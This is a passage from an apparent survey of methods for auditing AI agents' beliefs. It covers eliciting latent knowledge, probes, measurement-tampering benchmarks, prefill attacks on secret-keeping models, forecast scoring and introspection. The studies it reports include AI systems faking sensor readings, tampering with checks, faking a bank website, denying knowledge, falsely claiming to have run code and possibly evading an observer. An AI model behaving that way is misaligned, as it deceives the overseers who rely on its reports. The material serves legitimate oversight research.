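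Much of their evidence on evaluation awareness fits both explanations. Test transcripts look more like tests than real ones do, so a decoder that recovered some of the text and made its own inference from it would also flag them more often. Rewriting the prompts to look realistic lowered the NLA's measurements or left them unchanged in all 11 evaluations where they tried it, but this also changed the text. Steering the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested raised and lowered the measurements as expected in all six evaluations, which is better evidence that the NLA responds to the activations. But the direction came from prompts that announced a test, so the NLA might be detecting something like the announcement rather than a conclusion the model had reached on its own.

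The simplest control is to give another language model only the visible text and ask it what the agent believes. The decoder deserves credit only for what it gets right that this model does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say a model with the full text would probably do well on the tests they used to track the NLAs' progress, so those scores can't show that reading activations adds anything.

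As another control, Gurnee and colleagues gave identical prompts to a model with the planted reward-model objective and a model without it. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the J-lens's top 25 words for the first model, even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never for the second. The prompts can't explain the difference. The J-lens also contains no information about the fictional Oxford paper, which makes the NLA's similar findings more credible.

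An auditor can reduce random errors by generating several descriptions of the same activation and of its neighbours, and giving more weight to claims that keep appearing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recurred across nearby tokens were more likely to be true. But repetition won't remove a consistent bias. For example, a decoder that infers a test from the name "test-01" may do so every time.

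Agreement between tools is stronger evidence when the tools have different weaknesses. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations by how highly the J-lens ranked "fictional" and "simulation", and compared the scores with the NLA's verdicts on evaluation awareness, which gave an AUROC of 0.853. They also gave an automated investigator either J-lens or NLA readouts and asked it to assess 18 claims about six transcripts. It did about equally well with both on four transcripts. On the Russian conversation it averaged 9.9 out of 10 with the NLA but 6.0 with the J-lens, which showed nothing specifically Russian before the word "vodka". The correct answers came from the NLA paper, so the comparison favoured the NLA. The faulty training data and the "champagne" test suggest that the NLA was right here, but without them an auditor could not have told which of the two conflicting tools to trust.

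As *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) points out, reading a lens doesn't by itself show what causes a model's behaviour. An auditor can conveniently test this with an NLA by editing the description, running both versions through the reconstructor and adding the difference to the model's activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this while Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose second line would normally end in "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, and the steering worked about half the time.

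Their other test comes closer to editing a belief. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model with the edited version, which made odd answers more common than steering in a random direction did. The edit did not ask for an odd number, so the result suggests the description had captured what the model took the reward to be. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the effect did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

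## Asking the agent: reports, predictions and the problem of honest answers

An auditor can also ask the agent a question such as "Is this server live or a copy?" This takes almost no effort, and a language model will answer in plain words, but it is hard to know whether to trust the answer. Much of a model's training rewards answers that people judge to be good, and those are the true answers only as long as people can tell true answers from false ones.

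The subject of the question also matters. An agent can answer a question about the world, such as "Is this server a copy?", well without any insight into its own workings. But if an auditor asks "Did you think it was a copy when you deleted the files?", the agent may have no reliable way to find out what it thought.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known account of why it is hard to train an AI to answer honestly about the world. Its example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so an AI operates it.

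The AI relies on a *predictor*, a transition model that predicts what the camera will record next, given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The AI searches many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best. Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but people can judge the videos.

This search will find any plan that makes the video look good. One such plan is to put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens while a robber leaves with the real one. Extra cameras would make this harder, but the AI would then search for plans that fool all of them.

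The predictor must have worked out that the picture would be there, or it couldn't have predicted the video correctly. The fact is somewhere inside the predictor but doesn't appear in its output. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report such facts.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, including tampering that anyone would spot. They hope its answers will remain true in cases they can't judge.

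Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce. A *direct translator* reports where the predictor believes the diamond is. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that instead.

| What happens | Used in training? | Direct translator: "Is it there?" | Human simulator: "Is it there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
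| The robber takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| The robber covers the camera clumsily | Yes | No | No |
| The robber fakes the video perfectly | No | No | Yes |

The human simulator and the honest alternative give the same answers throughout training, so they get the same score. If the people who supply the answers ever make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores better. An owner who relied on the human simulator would again have an AI that does well by fooling the camera.

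### A proposed fix and its counterexample

Christiano and colleagues test each proposal with a game between a builder, who suggests a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who needs to find only one plausible case in which it would fail. They require a method to work even in the worst case because one that works on human-level AI might fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving little time to find another.

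In one of the builder's proposals, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then supplies the training answers. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training, while a direct translator gets it right.

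The breaker responds with a better simulator, which reasons like a person who checks all hundred flaws. It finds flaw 9 and gets the right answer too. It fails only when the predictor has missed the operator's trick, and then the direct translator fails as well, so the training score again can't distinguish them. Once the vault is in use, however, the AI may find an attack that depends on physics no human knows, such as a way to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator would report the theft, but the simulator would not, because it can use only human concepts.

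Other proposals penalise the simulator for the way it computes its answers. The predictor normally works out that the robber takes the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so designers could favour reporters that need only the early steps. The breaker imagines a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. The predictor can then work out that people will think the diamond is safe before it works out whether the theft will happen. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will stay or that people will believe it stayed. The penalty would favour this reporter over an honest one.

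### Concepts that don't match

The builder could try to teach people the missing physics, with help from AI assistants if necessary. Christiano and colleagues object that training a network may produce predictive knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow. People could instead adopt the model of the world that best predicts the videos, but that model might contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond. This is an *ontology mismatch*, in which the AI and the people divide the world into different things.

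Some mismatches are easy to bridge. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, a simple procedure can check which points contain the diamond and whether they are inside the vault. It would be harder if an AI forecast events from principles of sociology that never refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases where the quantities inside the AI are useful for prediction but don't correspond to anything people have words for.

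Auditors could meet a mild version of this problem when they ask whether an agent believes it is in a test. Suppose the agent tracks whether its actions will have lasting effects, and doesn't represent "test" or "real use". A practice server loaded with real customers' records is a test environment, but leaking those records would do lasting harm. The agent's belief about the server could be accurate, yet neither "yes" nor "no" would express it. Two auditors could read the same activations correctly and still disagree about how to translate them into an answer.

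*core assumptions of elk* argues that ELK is solvable only if the diamond is a natural concept for both the people and the predictor. Otherwise, there may be no way to distinguish translating the predictor's knowledge from simulating a human. ELK would then depend on something like Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues are a little more hopeful, since people might find it obvious that a translation was right once they saw it. They wanted to describe how people would recognise it, but had no general method for doing so.

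### Quirky models

Experiments can test the more modest hope that a probe trained where people can check the answers keeps working where the model's own answers are wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". When checking sums with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, a model accepts an answer only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 of these models by training eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions.

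They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, what is true and what the model is about to say are the same, so a probe could learn either. Bob's prompts reveal which one it learned. The score is the share of the gap that the probe recovers between following Bob's mistakes and following the truth:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best probe, which used labelled examples and compared the activations for the two possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap. A harder test, closer to the problem of the vault, used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. On this test the best probe recovered 75%, which is an AUROC of about 0.79, given an average floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. It recovered more than 80% for addition and multiplication, but only 49% for subtraction and 40%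 for science questions. CCS, the unsupervised truth-finding method, recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15% when trained on everything.

Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that needed no examples of Bob. It learned how the probes' outputs normally varied from layer to layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged departures from that pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

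These results are encouraging for auditing an agent that knows the truth and says something else. However, most of the models' knowledge probably came from their original training, and the light training that followed only taught them when to depart from it. An agent that had learned over a long period to mislead people might store the truth less accessibly. The experiment also can't rule out that the probe is a human simulator, because competent people know the answers to these questions, and a probe that tracked what such people believe would have scored just as well.

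### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a vault, then a robber and a protector run a few commands. Three checks then test whether the vault holds something as shiny as a diamond, whether it holds something as hard as one, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, which passes the hardness check, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass.

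The researchers trained a small model to predict the results of the checks. They then tried to use the model's activations to separate real successes from fakes, in which all three checks passed although the diamond was gone. The methods could use reliable answers only for simple programs without tampering.

One of the better methods used cases where tampering only partly worked. If two checks pass and the third fails, someone has probably tampered. A probe can learn from these cases what tampering looks like inside the network, then be used to detect the same signs when all the checks pass.

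Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, though the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. They did less well on stories in which an AI has to meet a profit target and may fake the bank's website instead. Such a probe was almost perfect there, and no other method came close. Some probes trained only on trustworthy stories tended to rate the fakes above the real successes. On a more realistic task, deciding whether a function that passes its tests is correct, no method significantly narrowed the gap between the baselines and that kind of probe.

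These reversed results and the lie probes that rated some lies as more honest than the truth both show that the worry about the two reporters has an empirical basis.

### The research in 2025 and 2026

Christiano and colleagues expected that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards a solution or gained a clear sense of why the problem was hard. Much recent experimental work addresses a narrower problem, in which a model knows one specific thing and has been trained not to reveal it.

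In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to keep a secret word, like the models used to test activation oracles. Both questioning alone and internal tools such as the logit lens could recover the word. A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), used three families of models, one of which falsely denies knowing the user's gender. The most effective technique in every setting was the *prefill attack*, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue. This presumably works because training a model to deny something when asked doesn't teach it to stop once its reply has started to reveal the secret. The attack requires a service that allows prefilling, but not access to activations.

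Other researchers train or steer the model to report honestly what it knows. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona to do this, on the grounds that a persona can use the model's internal states directly, while an external decoder has to interpret them. *MechELK* (2026) locates activations that seem to carry a fact, intervenes on them to rule out coincidences, then steers the model towards stating the fact. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

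Nobody could calculate a figure like that without knowing the right answers. These projects have made progress on secrets that humans can name and check, but they don't show what would happen with an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

### Scoring predictions

Predictions avoid part of this difficulty because the auditor can later observe the right answer. The auditor asks the agent how likely a command is to succeed, runs the command and compares the forecast with the result. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

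Suppose three agents each forecast whether five commands will work, and four of them do:

| Forecast for every command | Score for each success | Score for the failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.196 |

The agent that gave 99% was right as often as the one that gave 80%, but it was overconfident and scored worse. Five commands are far too few to judge an agent, so a real audit would use hundreds.

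The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an agent believes that an event has probability q and reports p, it should expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q. With q = 0.8, an honest report has an expected score of 0.16, while a claim of certainty has an expected score of 0.20. This matters only if the agent is trying to get a good score. An agent with something to gain from the auditor's mistake may accept a worse one.

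Forecasts of this kind test the agent's transition model directly. They can also test its beliefs about the present state, if the auditor can find an outcome that is more likely in one possible state than in the other. An agent that thinks a company network is a mock-up should expect no reply if it emails a customer. The auditor can therefore test whether the agent thinks the customer is real by asking for the probability of a reply within a day, and can check the forecast against what happens. But a low forecast could also mean that the agent thinks customers ignore their email.

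### Checking forecasts against each other

An auditor can sometimes find a mistake in an agent's predictions before the outcome is known, because the predictions are inconsistent with each other. Suppose an agent says there is a 50% chance that restarting a server will erase its logs and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100%. If the agent were willing to bet at its own odds, an auditor could sell it a 50p ticket that pays £1 if the logs are erased and a 60p ticket that pays £1 if they aren't. The auditor would collect £1.10 and pay out £1 whatever happened.

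Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, made this kind of guaranteed profit into a general measure. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, it is

V = −2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

The server forecasts give V ≈ 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss adding up to 100% by ten points, but they give V ≈ 0.06 because a ten-point error counts for more when probabilities are near 0% or 100%.

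Paleka and colleagues used ten rules of probability. One concerns conditional forecasts. If an agent gives a 30% chance that a backup will fail and a 50% chance that data will be lost if it does, then it should give a 15% chance that both will happen. An agent that gives 25% instead has broken the rule, even though each of its three forecasts looks reasonable on its own.

One study tested forecasters built on eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using questions from prediction markets and news articles. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. For some of the ten consistency checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, while others carried little information. This may be partly because some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A program that always answers 50% passes seven of the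 ten, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that also answered related questions and adjusted its answers to be consistent with each other. It did better on the consistency checks they had optimised for, but not on the other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate. So an auditor who trains away inconsistency may lose a useful warning sign without getting a better forecaster. Consistency isn't evidence of honesty either, since an agent that lies carefully can also give consistent answers.

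These checks are useful mainly because they work now on questions that will take years to settle. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks for forecasts about events up to 2028.

### Predictions that escape the check

An auditor cannot score a forecast if its outcome never becomes observable. For example, an agent may believe that a command will secretly copy customers' data to an outsider who never uses it, and no log may record the copying. The auditor could instead ask what the logs will show and score that answer, but this has the same problem as asking what the SmartVault's camera will show. An agent can predict every log entry perfectly, including entries an intruder has faked, without telling the auditor that they are fake.

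Forecasts about actions that nobody takes are equally hard to score. If the agent chooses one of two commands, only that command produces an outcome. The auditor can try the other one in a copy of the environment if the copy matches the original in the ways that affect the outcome.

A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose an agent warns that an update has a 90% chance of corrupting a database, and the engineers cancel the update. If the auditor then scores the forecast against the intact database, its squared error is 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1, even though the warning may have been correct. A worse problem is that an agent trying to score well can cause a crash it has forecast. Auditors can reduce both problems by hiding forecasts from decision-makers and scoring the agent only on events it can't influence. But this scoring leaves out the effects of the agent's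 own actions, which auditors most want to know about.

### Training a model to describe itself

Auditors can generate as many checkable questions as they like about a model's behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses such questions to train a new role, the *observer*, which shares its weights with the assistant that talks to users. The observer can draw on the computation behind the assistant's replies. The assistant doesn't see the questions put to the observer, so they don't affect what it does next.

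In the first of two training stages, the observer learns from example answers. For some questions, it sees a user's message and has to predict what the assistant will do, and the researchers take the correct answer from five of the assistant's actual responses. For others, the researchers instruct the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer has to explain the assistant's behaviour without seeing the instruction.

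The second stage uses reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before it answers. The observer estimates how likely the assistant would be to do something if the researchers made a particular edit to the prompt. The researchers then run the edited prompt many times and use the Brier score to reward accurate estimates. In a separate multiple-choice task, the wrong options describe how four other models responded, so the observer needs more than a general idea of how chatbots behave.

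The researchers trained an observer on the model Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on five tasks it hadn't trained on. These included detecting when the assistant had changed a moral judgement to please the user, proposed cheating on a coding task, or falsely claimed to have run code.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
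| A different model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracles | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row is the paper's main evidence that the observer benefits from access to the assistant's internals. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both of those models did worse than an outside model without such training. The training may have suited them badly. The gap between 0.907 and 0.828 is a safer estimate of the observer's advantage over an outsider.

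These scores come from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer. When the observer instead reasoned and then stated a probability in words, its average score was 0.823, up from 0.719 before the second stage and about the same as an outside model's 0.822. The researchers suspect that a single stated number loses information. An auditor who can only read the observer's words should expect a score closer to 0.823.

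As a side effect, the training made ordinary follow-up questions to the assistant much more informative, raising the average from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers don't know whether the assistant became better at describing itself or whether its behaviour became easier to interpret.

The observer has one advantage over the SmartVault's reporter: its training answers come from what the assistant did, so a simulator of human opinion would score worse whenever people misjudge the assistant. But this helps only with questions about behaviour. No sample of the assistant's responses can settle whether it believes a server is a copy. The task closest to reading a belief was to detect when a dangerous context led the assistant to give an answer it didn't believe. The observer did slightly worse on this task than the best alternative.

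The researchers tested only one model, with its chain of thought turned off, and the cheating test had just 40 examples. They didn't try models with deliberately hidden objectives. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

### Is there anything to report?

An observer could do well by learning patterns in the assistant's behaviour, without any access to what the assistant represents. The paper leaves open whether this is what happens. Other researchers have tried to find out by planting a known state in a model and asking the model what it detects.

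In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the activations for a known concept to a model's own activations, then asked the model about its internal state. Models sometimes detected the addition and named the concept correctly. Some could also draw on their earlier intentions to distinguish their own words from words inserted into their replies. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best among the models tested, but Lindsey calls this introspective ability highly unreliable.

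A model's naming the concept is weak evidence on its own, since adding a concept's activations makes a model more likely to mention it. Noticing that something is wrong is more interesting, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models couldn't reliably distinguish interference with their activations from manipulation of the text they were reading. The models may just detect that something is unusual. In a second kind of test, models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well, so the models' success didn't show that they had special access to their internals.

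In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a standard that suits auditors. A model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model might guess that its temperature is high because its text looks erratic, but any reader could make the same guess. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition but fail this one. The observer for Qwen3.6-27B is a better candidate for introspection, since it beat a much more capable outside model on average, at least when the researchers read its answer probabilities directly.

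In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of research on planted concepts and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looked like introspection. Many models, for example, deny having mental states as part of the identity they present, which affects their answers. The strongest candidates for introspection are commercial models whose activations outsiders can't edit, so Shiller argues that researchers with access should have to show that those models are different. These findings don't contradict the observer's results, which concern a model trained to predict behaviour rather than one asked to notice a planted concept. But they are a good reason to distrust an untrained model's account of its own past beliefs. Such a model can infer from the transcript what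 it probably thought, much as an outsider would, and in the 2026 incidents the answers changed with the wording of the question.

Current models get some basic facts about themselves wrong. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally includes this information. They named the right family but not the version or size. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own capabilities. The models barely changed their estimates even when they could search the web and test themselves by writing code, and most of the change came from working out when their training data ended. Variengien suspects that their beliefs about themselves come largely from what people wrote about earlier models. If so, an agent that explains why it deleted a database may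 be describing what older systems were like.

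## Whether the beliefs found govern what the agent does

Suppose a probe correctly shows that an agent believes a server is live. This won't help an overseer predict whether the agent will delete the server unless the agent's choice depends on that belief. The choice also depends on the agent's preferences, so Okcu and colleagues estimated both the beliefs and the preferences of a language model in a small maze.

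### A maze with a key and a door

The agent was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. It moved around a fixed 9×9 grid drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid but had no record of its earlier steps. It wrote out its reasoning, then chose to move left, right, up or down. If it tried to move into a wall, it stayed where it was. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions in 200 runs.

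The state has three parts: the agent's position, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open. Okcu and colleagues trained a probe for each part, multiplied the three probabilities, and rescaled the products to add up to 1 over the 142 possible states. They read this belief twice per decision, before the model had reasoned and just before it moved. For comparison, they made the model choose a move without reasoning.

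To estimate preferences, they used *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for actions that earn it. The inverse method starts with the actions and looks for preferences that would explain them. In this version, each state s has a value g(s), calculated as a weighted sum of the model's typical activations in that state. The method assumes that the agent tends to move to states with higher values:

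p(a | s) = exp(g(sₐ)) / Σ exp(g(s_b))

Here sₐ is the state that action a leads to, and the sum covers all four actions b. If the four actions lead to states worth 2, 1, 0 and 0, the agent should choose them about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the time. Fitting means adjusting the weights to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the agent's actual actions.

### Splitting regret into two parts

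Suppose an agent gives an 80% chance that a server is live and a 20% chance that it is a disposable copy. It can leave the server running or delete it, and its values are:

| Choice | If live (80%) | If a copy (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it running | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Delete it | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Choose after learning the truth | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

The agent deletes the server. An agent that had the same values but knew the truth would expect 1.2, so the total expected regret, Δ, is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.

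Half of this is the *belief-action gap*, R. Without further information, leaving the server alone would have raised the agent's expected value from 0.4 to 0.8, so R = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The other half is the *value of perfect information*, I, which is how much the agent could gain by learning the truth before choosing, so I = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

In general, if Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and E is the average over the agent's estimated belief, then

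R = maxₐ′ E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

I = E[maxₐ′ Q(s, a′)] − maxₐ′ E[Q(s, a′)]

Δ = R + I

An agent that always chooses the best action given its beliefs has R = 0, however wrong those beliefs are. The quantity I is the most the agent should be willing to give up for a perfectly reliable status check, and it doesn't depend on which action the agent took.

### What reasoning changed

Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities for every decision and reported them separately for 762 decisions in states absent from the probes' training data.

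| Average | All decisions: before reasoning | After | Unseen states: before reasoning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total regret, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Vagueness of the belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

In a known state, the fitted formula predicts that the agent will choose the better of two actions about 1.6 times as often as the other if it is worth 0.467 more, and about 1.3 times as often if it is worth 0.268 more.

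Reasoning seems to have brought the agent's moves closer to those that would be best given its beliefs, even though the decoded beliefs became vaguer. In unseen states, the position probe's top prediction was within one square of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards.

But a vaguer belief can reduce R without changing behaviour. If the belief about the server shifts from 80/20 to 67/33, leaving the server running and deleting it are both worth about 0.67. The agent still deletes the server and has the same values, but R falls from 0.4 to zero and I rises from 0.4 to 0.67. Total regret hardly changed in unseen states, so this effect could explain much of the apparent improvement there. The researchers also fitted the agent's values separately before and after reasoning, which makes the two sets of numbers harder to compare, though R fell at every setting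 of the value scale they tried.

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026), which doesn't rely on inferred values, gives better evidence that reasoning narrows the gap. It compares models' judgements of whether a task needs an external tool with whether they then use one. On tasks that all required tools, a Qwen3 model that didn't reason first was 42.6 percentage points more likely to judge a tool necessary but not use one than to use one after judging it unnecessary. For the reasoning version of the model, the difference was 2.0 points.

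The decoded beliefs may have become vaguer because the activations just before a move mostly represent the chosen move. The model can still attend to the grid in the prompt, so a vague readout at that point doesn't show that the agent has lost track of its location.

### Correct reports and bad moves

The cases in which the model reported a wall and then walked into it don't depend on inferred values either. But there were only three, out of 13 decisions the researchers chose mainly because they went wrong, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. The model also gave its reports in a separate run, so it may have noticed the wall only because someone asked about it.

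In a comparison across 15 states, asking the model whether each neighbouring square was blocked was more accurate than probing for the answer. The model's answers were always right, while the probes' accuracy before reasoning ranged from 73% to 100%, depending on the direction.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the reasoning text also stated a clear conclusion. In nearly all of these, the preference had settled before the text stated the conclusion, typically 523 tokens earlier.

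The model's preferred move changed an average of six times per decision before it settled. For a smaller set of decisions, the researchers had the model report six facts about its surroundings as it reasoned. Of 682 changes of preference, only 14 came with a change in whether any of those reports was correct. In 161 cases the preference went from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six reports stayed correct, so an overseer checking only those facts would have had no warning.

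The reports still improved predictions of whether the model's preferred move was about to get worse. Adding them to information about the model's confidence and progress raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.273 to 0.334 (guessing would give 0.066).

### Editing text and editing activations

The researchers first tested what controlled the agent's choice by editing its reasoning text. They gave the model one grid with part of the reasoning from a different decision, which had led to a different move. On average, the model gave the move from that other decision a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made on the grid it was shown only 13% to 17%.

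A single sentence could have a similar effect. Adding a line that said the model's second choice was correct made the model switch to it every time if it had given the move it would otherwise have made less than a 70% chance. It still switched 62.5% of the time when that chance was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where a probe could predict how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations at one layer for those tokens with activations from another decision produced the intended move at most 20.8% of the time.

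These experiments don't directly test whether beliefs control actions. The added sentence told the model which move to make, and the activation edits targeted its choice of move. Neither changed a fact about the environment, such as whether there was a wall to the left, to see if the agent would respond. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the failed edits also don't show that the activations are unused. Better-aimed edits might work, as they did in Sokoban.

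### An earlier study that blamed the map

Several of the same researchers had previously reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the same model walk to a goal through grids ranging from 7×7 to 15×15. They trained a nonlinear probe to identify what was in each square and used it to reconstruct the agent's apparent map of the grid. These maps were about 75% accurate before reasoning and 60% afterwards.

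Arghal and colleagues then worked out which moves would have been best if the decoded map had been the real one. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% on average were right on the decoded map. The share ranged from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls. They concluded that many apparent failures came from an inaccurate map, and that the agent was still pursuing its goal.

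The percentages overstate the support for that conclusion. Some moves that are wrong on the real grid will be right on an inaccurate map by chance, especially in open grids, where two of the four moves often lie on a shortest route. Overall, the real grid also accounted for more of the agent's moves than the decoded map did (about 87% against 82.5%). The researchers suggest that choosing a single position each for the agent and the goal hid the agent's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid, but each extra candidate makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

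The two studies conflict less than they appear to. If false maps explain 58% of the failures, the other 42% have other causes, including failures to act on a correct belief. Okcu and colleagues also used only a 9×9 grid, the size at which false maps explained the smallest share of failures in the earlier study (42.4%).

Arghal and colleagues take an inaccurate decoded map as evidence that the agent's own map is inaccurate. But the model's near-perfect answers about neighbouring squares suggest that at least some of the inaccuracy comes from the probe. If so, some failures that the earlier study attributes to false beliefs were failures to use information the model had or could easily have read from the grid. Settling this would require changing the map inside the model and checking whether its moves change accordingly. Arghal and colleagues tried this in preliminary edits that moved the agent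 or the goal, and the agent's choices changed only when they edited every layer at once.

### The trouble with inferred values

The belief-action gap is only as reliable as the estimate of what the agent wants, and this estimate is the weakest part of Okcu and colleagues' method. In states it hadn't trained on, their value model correctly predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for picking one of four moves at random. A large R may therefore mean that the agent ignored its beliefs or that the researchers misjudged its values.

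The method can also err in the other direction, because the values come from the same kind of behaviour they are meant to explain. If an agent keeps walking into a certain wall, the method could assign a high value to staying in that spot, and R would then be low for what was plainly a mistake.

One solution is to use tasks with known payoffs. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models, including gpt-oss-20b, play simple games repeatedly against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The prompt listed the payoffs. A probe estimated what each model believed about the opponent, and the researchers calculated the best reply to that belief. In about 95% of games, this reply would have earned more than the model's own play.

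However, a linear predictor given only the game's history estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. That estimate mostly requires counting past moves, and the probe may have done some of the counting itself. The models also earned less than they would have by acting on their stated beliefs, which is more telling. They had to reply with a single letter, and letting them reason first might have narrowed the gap.

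*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's stated beliefs without assuming anything about what the model values. For example, a model might give each patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease. If that figure reflects all the model's information about their risk, the patients it diagnoses should be no more likely to have the disease than those it clears. If they are more likely to have it, the model has used information that its stated belief leaves out.

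All 16 combinations of four models and four medical datasets failed this test. Compared with using the model's stated probability alone, adding its decision reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the other three models, including two versions of GPT-5. A second test checked whether a model's choices shifted consistently as its stated probability rose. Nine combinations clearly passed and one clearly failed. For the stronger models, stated beliefs are therefore an incomplete but fairly good guide to decisions. Yamin and colleagues warn that a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could still pass both tests.

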